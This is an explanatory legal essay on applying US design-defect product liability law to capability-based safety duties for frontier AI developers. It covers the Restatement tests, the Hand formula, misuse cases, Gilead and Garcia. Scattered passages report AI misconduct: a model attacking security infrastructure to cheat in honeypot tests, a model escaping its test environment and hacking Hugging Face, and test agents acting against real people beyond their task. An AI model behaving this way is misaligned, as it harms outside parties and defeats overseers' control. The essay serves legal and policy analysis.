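# Design defect tests as a standard for AI safety duties based on model capabilities

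## What is a design defect, and what is a duty based on capability?

Product liability is the branch of tort law that lets people injured by a product recover money from the businesses that made or sold it. A tort is an act or omission that causes harm the law recognizes, such as a surgeon amputating the wrong leg. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, and judges developed most of it case by case. One basis for a product liability claim is a design defect, a flaw in the product's plan that every unit shares and that makes the product unreasonably dangerous.

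Tort law already covers frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out that everyone, including AI companies, owes a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people's bodies or property. Many legal scholars want to apply stricter or more specialized rules, such as product liability.

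A separate line of thought, from AI safety, ties a developer's obligations to what its model can do. A capability-based duty is a legal safety duty that begins when a model has a dangerous capability, or when testers show that it has one. "Dangerous capability" here means something a model can do that could cause serious harm or materially help someone cause it. The main difference from an ordinary tort claim is that nobody has to be hurt first.

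### What an injured person has to prove

Suppose a portable electric heater falls over and sets fire to a carpet, and the owner sues the manufacturer for negligence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), she ordinarily has to prove four things. First, the manufacturer owed her a duty of care. Second, it breached that duty, for example by skipping a tip-over test that a careful company would have run. Third, she suffered an injury that courts recognize. Fourth, the breach caused the injury, which means that the fire would not have happened without the breach and that the connection was direct enough. Whether it was direct enough typically depends on whether the manufacturer could reasonably have anticipated the injury.

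The injury requirement is likely to be harder to meet in AI cases than in heater cases. Courts readily hear negligence claims over burns or burnt carpets but are less willing to hear claims over purely economic losses, such as lost revenue. If an intruder shuts down a company's network for a week, the company may lose little besides revenue.

Under strict liability, a manufacturer can have to pay even if it took every possible precaution. The heater's owner would have to show that a commercial seller sold the heater, that it was defective when sold, that she was hurt, and that the defect caused the injury. One rationale, as the Congressional Research Service explains, is that a business can usually bear or insure against the loss more easily than the person it injured.

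Product liability is only partly strict, though lawyers often describe it as strict. Van der Merwe and colleagues call it a mix of strict standards and others closer to negligence, and the mix varies from state to state. Design defect cases tend to be closer to negligence because the argument is usually about whether the manufacturer could reasonably have done better.

### Three kinds of product defect

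The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of the law called Restatements, which many courts follow. Its 1965 summary had a single phrase for all bad products: a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, adopted in the late 1990s, replaced this with three categories, each with its own legal standard. The heater could fall into any of them:

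- It has a manufacturing defect if one unit leaves the factory with a badly soldered wire. That unit departs from the manufacturer's own plan.
- It has a design defect if no unit has a switch that cuts the power when the heater tips over, a switch was feasible at reasonable cost, and leaving it out made the heater unreasonably dangerous. Every unit matches the plan, and the plan is the problem.
- It has a warning defect if the heater is safe on an open floor but the manufacturer failed to tell buyers to keep it away from curtains.

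A claim's category can decide the case. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of an open law casebook, reproduces a 2007 decision of the Supreme Court of Texas, *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma*. A jury had awarded $215,380 to the owner of a nearly new pickup truck whose rear axle assembly came apart. The trial judge had asked the jurors whether a condition of the truck made it unreasonably dangerous, but not whether the truck departed from Ford's specifications. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial because jurors with those instructions might have based their verdict on a design defect, and in Texas a plaintiff can win on design only by proving that a safer alternative existed.

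Dangerous abilities in AI models look much more like design problems than manufacturing ones. Every copy of a model is the same, so there is no bad unit to hold up against the good ones. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), doubts that even egregious misbehavior by a model would count as a manufacturing defect. (He also notes that no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product at all.)

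Under section 2 of the Restatement, a product is either defective or not at the time of sale, and the relevant risks are the foreseeable ones. Injury matters only under section 1, which makes the seller liable for harm that the defect causes. A heater with no tip-over switch is therefore already defective on the shop shelf, although nobody can sue over the defect until it causes harm. Harm can also occur without a defect. Open Casebook, a collection of legal teaching materials, gives the example of a driver who crashed into a bicycle shop in a car that, as far as anyone could tell, worked properly. The shop's owners suffered a loss, but nothing about it suggested that the car was defective.

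### How developers make and release a frontier model

A frontier model consists of an enormous collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, describes how developers set these weights. They first collect and clean a huge body of text and other data, then pre-train the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. In Ramakrishnan's simplified example of pre-training, a program feeds the model "The cat sat on a", compares the model's guess with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights so that the next guess will be slightly better. After many repetitions, the model is good at continuing text and not much else.

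Later training, or post-training, makes the model useful. Developers show it examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rewards some outputs and penalizes others. This method has produced very large gains on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Some of those gains extend to dangerous tasks, since a system that writes working code can also help write malware.

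Developers test for such abilities with capability evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do when testers push it to perform at its best. Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests, such as a request to attack a named company, but leaves the underlying ability in place. Capability removal keeps an ability out of the model by filtering the training data, or takes it out by altering the trained model. Developers can also add other safeguards around a finished model, such as a filter that blocks harmful inputs and outputs.

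The "plan" of such a product is less obvious than a heater's. Nobody at the company chose the individual weights, and Ramakrishnan stresses how hard they are for people to understand. People did choose the data, the rewards, the safeguards and how to release the model, so a claim about its design would presumably have to be about those choices.

Developers release models in two main ways. They can host a model on their servers, where they can filter requests, watch for abuse and update the model. Or they can release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and modify. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint effort of the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) describe open release as irreversible, because a company can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Users can also remove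 safeguards through further training and share the altered version. Doing this to the largest models takes serious computing power and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect the misuse risk from those models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors.

### Capability, tendency, access and harm

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can break into company networks. The public record on Astra is good enough to separate four things that people often confuse: what a model can do, what it tends to do, who can access it, and what harm results.

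OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra meets the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in the company's internal safety policy. Given the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The UK government's AI Security Institute then tested Astra and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models got in on every completed run, while an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. The fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

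The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The head start weakens the result somewhat. Switching off the safeguards doesn't weaken the result as a measure of capability, but it means the test can't be used to estimate how often the public version would help an intruder.

Tendency is measured separately from capability, and GPT-5.6 Sol was more inclined to overstep than Astra even though it is less capable at hacking. OpenAI built "honeypot" tests, in which a model with a very hard hacking task could cheat by attacking the surrounding security infrastructure instead. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Willingness to go along with bad requests is also a tendency. When testers used prompts designed to get around the safeguards, Astra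 refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests and Sol refused 59%. Astra's own refusals therefore did not stop about one request in twelve, though OpenAI runs separate filters behind them.

Specialists distinguish between measuring a model's capabilities and measuring its propensity to use them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, says that judging how likely a capability is to cause harm requires assessing the system's propensity to use it. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models makes a similar distinction. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, explains that developers following the code must consider a model's propensities and "affordances", roughly the tools and opportunities it has in use, as well as its capabilities.

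Access depends on how the developer releases a model. OpenAI initially planned to let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, and to extend access later through a program for defenders. If the company had published the weights instead, the model would have scored the same on every capability test, but any criminal group with enough hardware could have used it. Tse and colleagues therefore want more cautious capability thresholds for open-weight models.

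Harm is what the intrusion does to its victims, such as stealing their records or shutting down their factory. Safety engineers have terms for the steps that lead to it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for AI, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, a hazardous event as one that can cause harm, and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. By these definitions, Astra's hacking ability is a hazard and a break-in is a hazardous event. The size of the risk depends on factors that no capability test measures, such as who wants to attack whom and how well the targets defend themselves. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) makes the same criticism of capability thresholds in general, which it says mostly capture the possibility of harm. Many developers therefore look at marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond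 what people could already do without it, but they measure it against inconsistent baselines.

Harm can also occur with almost no outside access. In one hypothetical case from van der Merwe and colleagues, researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm during a test, and the worm escapes and damages millions of machines. In another, a user tells a released model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended. A criminal sets out to misuse the model only in the remaining case. Something close to the escape scenario happened in July 2026, when an OpenAI model broke out of a contained testing environment and, as Ramakrishnan recounts, hacked into another company's online database. The company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI has said that Astra was not involved.

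### Events that could start a legal duty

Lawmakers who want to impose a safety duty on developers have to pick the event that sets it off. There are four main candidates.

- The amount of computing power that goes into training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A former US executive order set a reporting threshold at 10^26. Both figures appear in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026).
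- A demonstrated capability, such as a test in which the model breaks into a well-defended network.
- A safety incident, in which a model does something dangerous or unauthorized, whether or not anyone can show an injury.
- An injury to a person or to property.

Compute is easy to count, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. But it is only a proxy for danger, and thresholds based on it go out of date quickly. In *AI Act Documents*, people who drafted the safety chapter of the EU code wrote that they had assumed its systemic risk obligations would cover only about 5 to 15 companies, and that the 10^25 figure might soon stop fitting that purpose. Capability gains increasingly come from post-training and from giving models more compute when they answer, so two models trained with similar amounts of compute could differ a lot in what they can do to a network.

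A demonstrated capability is much closer to the actual concern. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each already set capability levels in their voluntary policies that trigger stronger controls. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections. The weak point is measurement, because the worst behavior that testers find is typically only a lower bound on what a model could do, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Such a trigger will therefore miss some dangerous models, and a developer that tests half-heartedly may never set it off.

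Incidents provide evidence from outside the test, and they have also prompted voluntary action. OpenAI paused certain training runs for two weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the institute's own incident, in which AI agents in a cyber test took sustained action against real people, well outside their task. The institute suspended its highest-risk cyber evaluations in response. Some state statutes already require developers to report certain incidents. The drawback of relying on incidents is that the first one might be very bad.

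Tort law requires developers to take reasonable care from the start, and a careless developer breaches that duty before anyone is hurt. But a victim can sue only after an injury, so liability is harm-based, meaning that legal responsibility arises only after a person or property has been harmed. The prospect of a lawsuit can still change how a company behaves beforehand.

A trigger determines when a developer must act, but not what the developer must do. For example, "be safe once the model can break into networks" doesn't specify any precautions. The design defect test provides a standard for choosing them. Courts compare the product with a feasible safer version and decide whether leaving out the safer version was unreasonable. However, they apply the test only after an injury, so the question is whether it could also define what a developer must do once a model has demonstrated a capability.

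Once testers had shown what the network-breaking model could do, such a duty would require its developer to adopt a safer version if the break-ins it prevented justified the added cost and the lost usefulness. The safer version might refuse more reliably, be open to fewer people, or never have learned the skill. A model without the skill would be substantially less useful, because defenders rely on the same skill to find the flaws they need to fix.

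## How do courts decide whether a safer design was reasonable?

The usual statement of the design defect test is section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability. Twerski and Henderson (2009), the law professors who drafted it, reviewed a decade of later court decisions in *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs* and concluded that plaintiffs in ordinary design cases rarely, if ever, reach a jury without evidence of a feasible safer design. They were judging their own work, so their reading of the cases deserves some suspicion, but their rule is the natural place to start.

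### The elements of section 2(b)

Under section 2(b), the injured person has to show that:

- the product carried foreseeable risks of harm;
- a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided those risks;
- the seller, or a business further up the supply chain, could have adopted that design; and
- leaving it out made the product "not reasonably safe".

A reasonable alternative design is a feasible safer design that prevents enough harm to justify its added cost and lost usefulness. The plaintiff also has to show that the defect caused her injury, as in any product case.

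Most of the argument is about whether leaving out the safer design made the product unreasonably unsafe. Under comment f, an official comment on the rule, a jury may weigh factors such as the likelihood and severity of foreseeable harm, the warnings that came with the product, and consumers' expectations, including those created by the seller's advertising. It may also weigh how the safer design would affect production costs, durability, repairs, appearance and the range of products on sale. Lost profits for the company and lost jobs in the industry don't count. FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions* explains that, under comment g, consumer expectations are an important factor but no longer an independent standard.

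The alternative design has to be safer overall, not just for the person who was hurt. In *Mikolajczyk v. Ford* (2008), an Illinois case, a drunk driver hit a Ford Escort from behind at high speed. The Escort driver's seat collapsed backward, and he suffered a fatal head injury. Ford argued that the yielding seat was safer for other drivers in other kinds of collision and may have spared the passenger behind him a worse injury. The state's supreme court ordered a new trial so that a jury could weigh these claims.

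The injured person doesn't have to build a prototype of the safer design, and sometimes she doesn't need an expert to describe it. If a stuffed toy has hard plastic buttons that a small child can pull off and choke on, jurors can work out a safer design themselves. For anything more complicated she will need an engineer, and judges exclude many engineers' opinions before trial. Federal judges do this under *Daubert*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision that requires them to screen expert testimony for reliability.

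Twerski and Henderson collected dozens of cases that ended this way. A claim over a coffee maker that tipped over and scalded a child failed because nobody had properly tested the proposed alternative. A claim over a stepladder failed because the plaintiff had no evidence of how much the new design would reduce the number or severity of accidents. In another ladder case, an appeals court threw out a jury's verdict because the plaintiff's expert had never evaluated the risks of his own design. A plaintiff who claims that an AI developer should have trained its model differently would presumably need test results too.

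Section 3 of the Restatement excuses the injured person from proving a safer alternative design when the product fails to perform its intended function. For example, someone hurt when the wings fall off a new aircraft in normal flight doesn't have to show how the wings could have been designed better. Comment e leaves open another exception for "manifestly unreasonable" designs, which have so little social value and are so dangerous that a court could call them defective even if nobody could make them safer. The standard example is an exploding novelty cigar.

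Comment e has helped plaintiffs very little. In the Iowa case *Parish v. Jumpking* (Justia, 2006), the plaintiff conceded that he had no alternative design to offer and argued that no trampoline could be safe, but the court declined to apply the comment. Twerski and Henderson admit that they added it under pressure from critics and kept it narrow, hoping to contain the idea. They found no court that had used the comment in its first ten years to condemn a whole category of products.

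### The Hand formula and a saw guard

The drafters wanted section 2(b) to capture Judge Learned Hand's formula for negligence without using the word "negligence". In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was away, and Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. He compared the burden of the precaution, B, with the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the loss it would cause, L. An owner who skips a precaution when B is less than P × L is negligent.

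For product designs the comparison has to be marginal, meaning that it covers only the extra cost of one change and the extra harm that the change prevents. The manufacturer has to make the change if:

added cost < (chance of injury without it − chance of injury with it) × cost of the injury

Suppose a table saw has no blade guard. Adding one would cost each buyer $25 in price and inconvenience, and would cut the chance of a serious hand injury over the saw's life from 3 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. If such an injury costs $200,000, the guard saves an average of 2/10,000 × $200,000, or $40 per saw. That is more than $25, so leaving out the guard is a defect. If the injury costs $100,000, the guard saves only $20 and leaving it out isn't a defect, even though some buyers will suffer injuries that a guard would have prevented. The break-even point is an injury that costs $125,000.

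Weighing the saw's total benefits against its total risks would give a different answer. At $200,000 per injury, the unguarded saw causes $60 of expected injury. If a typical owner values the saw at a few hundred dollars more than its price, it is much better than no saw, and the company would win. Twerski and Henderson call this approach "aggregative" and reject it. It can excuse a product that the company could have improved cheaply and condemn one that nobody could have improved.

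Whether a precaution is reasonable also depends on which precautions are already in place. Suppose a blade brake would prevent all of these injuries for $50. It would be worth fitting to the unguarded saw, where it would prevent $60 of expected injury, but not to a saw that already has the guard, where only $20 of expected injury remains. Replacing the guard with the brake wouldn't be worthwhile either, since it would cost an extra $25 to prevent that $20 of injury. An AI developer with several layers of safeguards would be in a similar position, as the value of the next layer depends on how much harm gets through the others.

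Jurors rarely see arithmetic like this. They hear competing experts on costs and risks and decide whether the design was reasonable. The formula also requires accident statistics, and the developer of a new kind of AI model mostly can't collect them the way a saw manufacturer can.

### The consumer expectations test

The older rule, section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts (1965), applies strict liability to unreasonably dangerous products. Under comment i, a product is unreasonably dangerous if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect given the community's common knowledge. Good whiskey is not unreasonably dangerous just because it makes people drunk, since everybody knows that it does, but whiskey with a poisonous contaminant is.

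This consumer expectations test spread to almost every state within a few years, according to Clune's *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (2024). It appealed partly because injured people no longer needed evidence about the manufacturer's decisions, and the manufacturer often held that evidence. The drafters, though, had mainly been thinking of manufacturing defects. Consumers know that a new car's brakes shouldn't fail as it leaves the dealership, but they have no particular view on how its floor should deform in a crash.

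The Supreme Court of California restricted the consumer expectations test for roughly this reason in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994). It reserved the test for cases in which everyday experience is enough to show that a design fell below minimum safety, such as a car that explodes while idling at a stoplight. In other cases, the jury has to hear expert testimony and weigh the design's risks against its benefits.

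The test can also defeat claims by the people it was meant to help. In *Halliday v. Sturm, Ruger* (2002), a three-year-old in Maryland found his father's pistol under a mattress, loaded it and killed himself. The plaintiffs listed several designs that would have made the gun harder for a small child to fire. They lost because the gun had worked as any consumer would expect.

A product with a reasonable design overall can still be unsafe for the use its seller advertises. A shopping channel promoted a roasting pan for 25-pound turkeys, and a buyer who cooked one burned herself because the pan's handles had room for only two fingers of each hand. In *Castro v. QVC* (1998), a federal appeals court held that the jury should have considered her expectations separately from the pan's risks and benefits.

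### California's burden of proof

California lets the injured person use either of two tests. A design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. The manufacturer bears the burden of proof on the second test. The rule comes from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), in which a construction worker jumped off a loader that seemed about to tip over and was hit by falling lumber.

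Under the state's standard jury instruction, CACI 1204, the plaintiff has to prove only that the defendant made or sold the product, that she suffered harm, and that the design was a substantial factor in causing it. She then wins unless the defendant proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Justice Groban (2026), in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*, describes this as weighing the gravity and likelihood of the danger against the feasibility, cost and drawbacks of a safer design. These are much the same considerations as under section 2(b).

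The burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence. Suppose the saw guard prevents either one or two injuries per 10,000 saws, and neither side can show which. At $200,000 per injury, the guard is worth either $20 or $40 per saw, and it costs $25. The injured person would lose under section 2(b), but would win in California. There will probably be very little evidence about rare AI-assisted disasters, so the burden of proof may be the most important difference between the states in AI cases.

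### How the states divide

Twerski and Henderson sorted the 50 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico as follows in 2009.

| Rule for ordinary design cases | Jurisdictions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The plaintiff must prove a reasonable alternative design | 25 | Texas, New Jersey, Michigan, New York |
| Risk-utility test, with an alternative design as one factor | 4 | Colorado, Illinois, Nevada, New Hampshire |
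| Either consumer expectations or risk-utility | 11 | California, Florida, Ohio, Washington |
| Consumer expectations only | 5 | Kansas, Maryland, Nebraska, Oklahoma, Wisconsin |
| "Unreasonably dangerous", with no further definition | 1 | Missouri |
| Unclear | 6 | Pennsylvania, Vermont, Wyoming |

Some of these states have since changed their tests. Wisconsin's legislature began requiring an alternative design in 2011. Pennsylvania's supreme court began allowing either of the two tests in 2014, and Florida's rejected section 2(b) in favor of consumer expectations in 2015. Clune estimates that about half the states have dropped or restricted the consumer expectations test.

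Twerski and Henderson think the labels exaggerate the disagreement. Missouri's supreme court has rejected every proposed formula, yet courts applying Missouri law uphold verdicts for plaintiffs who prove a safer design and dismiss claims when the plaintiff's design expert fails. Twerski and Henderson argue that this is unavoidable, because a product can be unreasonably dangerous only if the manufacturer should have designed it more safely or nobody should have sold it at all. Courts almost never accept the second claim, so in practice a case has to be about a safer design.

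I don't think their evidence quite supports "every". Plaintiffs' lawyers may present alternative designs because jurors find them persuasive, not because judges require them. One of their footnotes also describes a Florida appeals court that upheld a verdict against a cigarette company on consumer expectations alone, after finding that the plaintiff had offered no reasonable alternative. Clune objects that requiring an alternative design is unfair because it brings back the problems of proof that strict liability was supposed to remove. She would keep the consumer expectations test alongside risk-utility, and she argues that jurors can handle expert evidence under either test.

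### State of the art and industry custom

Lawyers use "state of the art" to mean what the industry normally does, the safest technology in commercial use, or the most advanced technology known. Comment d to section 2 adopts none of these meanings and instead requires the plaintiff to show that the manufacturer could practically have adopted the safer design when it sold the product. That will be hard if the product was already the safest on the market, but she can still win with a design that no company had used.

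Most courts judge a design by what the manufacturer could have known at the time of sale. A small minority judge it by what people know by the time of the trial. Those courts apply the same test, weighing risks against benefits, but they also consider what people learned after the sale.

Industry custom counts as evidence, but it doesn't settle the case. The classic authority is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugboats without working radios missed storm warnings and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Learned Hand held these owners responsible because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

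Manufacturers can still use industry custom in their defense. In *Kim v. Toyota* (2018), a driver whose pickup truck slid off a mountain road argued that electronic stability control, which Toyota sold as an option, should have been standard equipment. California's supreme court allowed evidence of what other truck manufacturers did because it could bear on the feature's costs and benefits. A frontier developer could likewise show that its competitors had left out the same safeguard, and why, but this alone wouldn't win the case.

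### A safer version or a different product

An alternative design has to leave the buyer with substantially the same product. The Supreme Court of Texas observed that a motorcycle would be safer with two more wheels and a cab, but would no longer be a motorcycle. A plaintiff who proposes that kind of change is arguing that nobody should sell motorcycles, and American courts leave that decision to legislatures.

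Alcoholic drinks are Twerski and Henderson's main example. Taking out the alcohol would protect people who abuse it but make the drink useless to the majority who don't. New York's courts applied similar reasoning to cigarettes. Plaintiffs proposed "light" cigarettes, with less tar and nicotine, as a safer alternative to regular ones. They lost because they hadn't shown that smokers of regular cigarettes would find light ones acceptable, and satisfying smokers was the product's only function.

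A New York case about a quick-drying lacquer sealer is a closer parallel to an AI model with a dangerous skill. The sealer caught fire because it contained a volatile solvent, which was also critical to its performance. The claim failed because the plaintiff had no competent evidence of a safer design.

The answer depends largely on how broadly the court defines the product. Comment e discusses a toy gun that fires hard pellets. If the product is "a toy gun", one that fires water or soft balls is a reasonable alternative, but if it is "a realistic toy gun that fires hard pellets", there is no alternative, because the danger is part of what the buyer wants. The comment gives no formula for choosing between these descriptions. Similarly, a model that can no longer break into networks could be a safer version of a general assistant or a different product from the one security teams were paying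 for.

### Misuse and crimes by other people

Manufacturers have to design for foreseeable misuse as well as proper use. Cigarette lighters aren't meant for toddlers, but toddlers predictably get hold of them, and courts have allowed claims that a lighter should have been child-resistant. In one factory case, a worker caught his hand while wiping the rollers of a running machine. A federal appeals court let the claim go forward even though he shouldn't have been cleaning the machine while it ran, because a guard could have prevented him from doing so.

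Cases in which someone uses a product to commit a crime are harder. The general rule in section 449 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts favors the victim, because a crime doesn't excuse the defendant if the defendant's conduct was careless because it risked that crime. A manufacturer can still argue that it owed the victim no duty, that the criminal was the real cause of the harm, or that the product worked as it should.

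All of these arguments appeared in some form in *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), which arose from the 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City. Victims sued the companies that had made the ammonium nitrate, which the bombers had bought as fertilizer and turned into an explosive. The federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case. It thought that so few people could find the right ingredients, mix them properly and set them off that the manufacturers had no reason to foresee such a bomb. The product defect claim also failed, because the ordinary consumer of fertilizer is a farmer, and the product was as safe as a farmer would expect.

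The ruling on foreseeability depended on how difficult the crime was. That reasoning is weaker when an AI model can do the difficult parts for the criminal, and a developer whose own tests showed this would struggle to call the crime unforeseeable. The ruling on consumer expectations would still be a problem for victims, because the model's consumer is the intruder, who got what he expected, rather than the person whose network he broke into.

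A federal judge in New York was more receptive in 2003, when he refused to dismiss claims, in litigation over the September 11 attacks, that Boeing should have built stronger cockpit doors. Hijacking was a known danger, and a door that keeps intruders out of the cockpit is feasible and doesn't change an airliner's basic function. The fertilizer victims could not point to an equally familiar safeguard.

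Gun and ammunition makers have mostly won design defect suits over shootings, even though shootings are foreseeable. In *McCarthy v. Olin* (1997), victims of a mass shooting on a Long Island commuter train sued the maker of the gunman's hollow-point bullets, which expand on impact. They lost because the bullets were meant to expand. Judge Guido Calabresi dissented, citing comment e to suggest that such bullets might be too dangerous to sell at all. In *Merrill v. Navegar* (2001), victims of a shooting in a San Francisco office tower lost because a California statute barred claims that a gun's risks outweighed its benefits.

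California repealed that statute the next year, but in 2005 Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which blocks most suits against gun companies over crimes committed with their products. The Act allows some design defect claims, but not where someone fired the gun in a deliberate criminal act. Because legislatures wrote so much of modern gun law, it is weak evidence of how courts would treat AI, whose developers have no comparable federal protection.

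### Gilead and the safer product that nobody had sold yet

In all of these cases, the plaintiffs challenged the product that had hurt them. In the *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*, the Supreme Court of California decided on August 3, 2026, that a drug company can't be liable for failing to bring out a safer product when its existing one isn't defective.

Gilead Sciences began selling the HIV drug TDF in 2001. Around the same time, it began studying a related drug, TAF, and gave it to 20 people in a two-week trial, with 10 others on TDF for comparison. It stopped developing TAF in 2004, resumed in 2010 and won approval in 2015. Patients who had suffered kidney, bone and tooth injuries while taking TDF alleged that Gilead knew TAF was safer and held it back until the patent on TDF was about to expire. They conceded that TDF, which some patients and doctors still prefer, was not defective. They sued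 instead for ordinary negligence, and a lower appeals court had let the claim proceed.

Justice Groban, writing for five of the seven justices, had "substantial doubt" that a manufacturer could ever owe such a duty if its product had no defect. Without settling that question, he assumed the duty might exist and created an exception to it for decisions about whether and when to develop and sell an allegedly safer drug.

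Groban's main reason was that a company can't know from an early trial that one drug is safer than another, and fewer than one in eight drugs that enter human trials win approval. Gilead had estimated that finishing the work on TAF would cost about $100 million. He also worried that a company that could face lawsuits over promising early results might decide not to study safer alternatives at all. Chief Justice Guerrero agreed with the result but would have held that every negligence claim against a manufacturer over its product requires a defect. Justice Evans dissented, arguing that the majority had given drug companies immunity even when they deliberately delay a drug they know is safer.

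The decision does not change ordinary design claims. Groban noted that patients could still try to show that a company had negligently designed an existing drug, perhaps because a better alternative was available. A person suing an AI developer would therefore want to argue that the released model was defective without the safeguard, rather than that the developer should have released a safer model sooner.

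In addition, some of the reasons for the exception apply to AI better than others. Developers can usually test a new filter or training method much faster than a drug company can run a large clinical trial, and they don't need anything like the approval required for a new drug. The concern about incentives applies more readily, since a developer might avoid looking for safer designs if its findings could later be used against it. Groban raised a similar concern about carmakers and automatic emergency braking, but the court expressly left open whether manufacturers outside the drug industry have a duty to sell a safer alternative.

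## Do courts and legislatures treat AI models as products?

Design defect law covers a released model only if the model is a product. The Restatement (Third) defines a product as tangible personal property that businesses distribute commercially, plus things such as electricity that people buy and use in a similar way, but it excludes services. A language model isn't tangible, and a hosted model looks a lot like a service, so developers have an obvious argument that this law doesn't apply to them.

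American judges have mostly avoided ruling on whether AI models in general are products by looking at particular features instead of the whole system. These decisions came early in the cases, when judges determine only whether a claim can go ahead. The best-known chatbot case settled before trial, and in July 2026 a California judge was still working out how to organize the largest group of pending chatbot cases.

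### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app for talking to chatbots called Characters, many of which imitate celebrities or fictional people. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, concerned Sewell Setzer III, who began using the app in April 2023, when he was 14. His parents saw him withdraw and quit his school basketball team. They took him to a therapist, who didn't know about the app and blamed social media. Sewell died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with a Character based on a figure from *Game of Thrones*. The app was then rated for ages 12 and up.

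His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google for product liability, negligence and deceptive practices, among other things. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Conway made no findings about what happened in her May 2025 decision.

Conway had precedents on both sides. Courts had refused to treat ideas as products, for instance when a mother claimed that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son. But a Florida trial court had treated the Lyft app as a product because the plaintiff, who had been hit by a Lyft driver, claimed that the app's design had distracted the driver.

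Some of Garcia's allegations were about what the Characters wrote, including sexual messages and remarks about suicide. She also alleged that the app's features were defective because it didn't check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and gave its Characters human mannerisms such as stuttering. Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app, but not so far as they arose from ideas or expressions within it. She let the product claims proceed because, in her view, the harmful conversations could not have happened without the alleged design defects.

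That reasoning favors plaintiffs. Almost any harmful output depends on some design choice, so Conway's distinction may exclude very few claims in practice.

Her ruling was also about the app, not the language model underneath it. Garcia's lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project went further than Conway's holding in *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), describing the core issue as whether the model itself was a defective product. Conway came closest to addressing the model when she considered Google's role. A component supplier is liable if the component is defective, or if the supplier substantially helped to build it into a product and this made the product defective. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the model and the computing power to run it, and that the model's humanlike manner made the app defective. Conway found this enough for the claim to proceed.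 A frontier developer whose model runs inside other companies' apps could face the same kind of claim.

Conway also found that the defendants plausibly owed Sewell a duty of care, since they had released something that created a foreseeable risk and could control it. She relied on allegations that they knew about the danger. Google had declined to release an earlier chatbot by the same engineers, citing its safety policies, and its employees had worried that users would read too much meaning into a chatbot's text. A developer's own capability evaluations could presumably also be evidence that it knew about a danger.

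No jury decided whether any of these features was defective or had caused Sewell's death. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The settlement covered the company, its founders and Google. Law professor Eric Goldman had warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like the one in this case might give plaintiffs false hope about how such cases will end.

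### Raine and the coordinated ChatGPT cases

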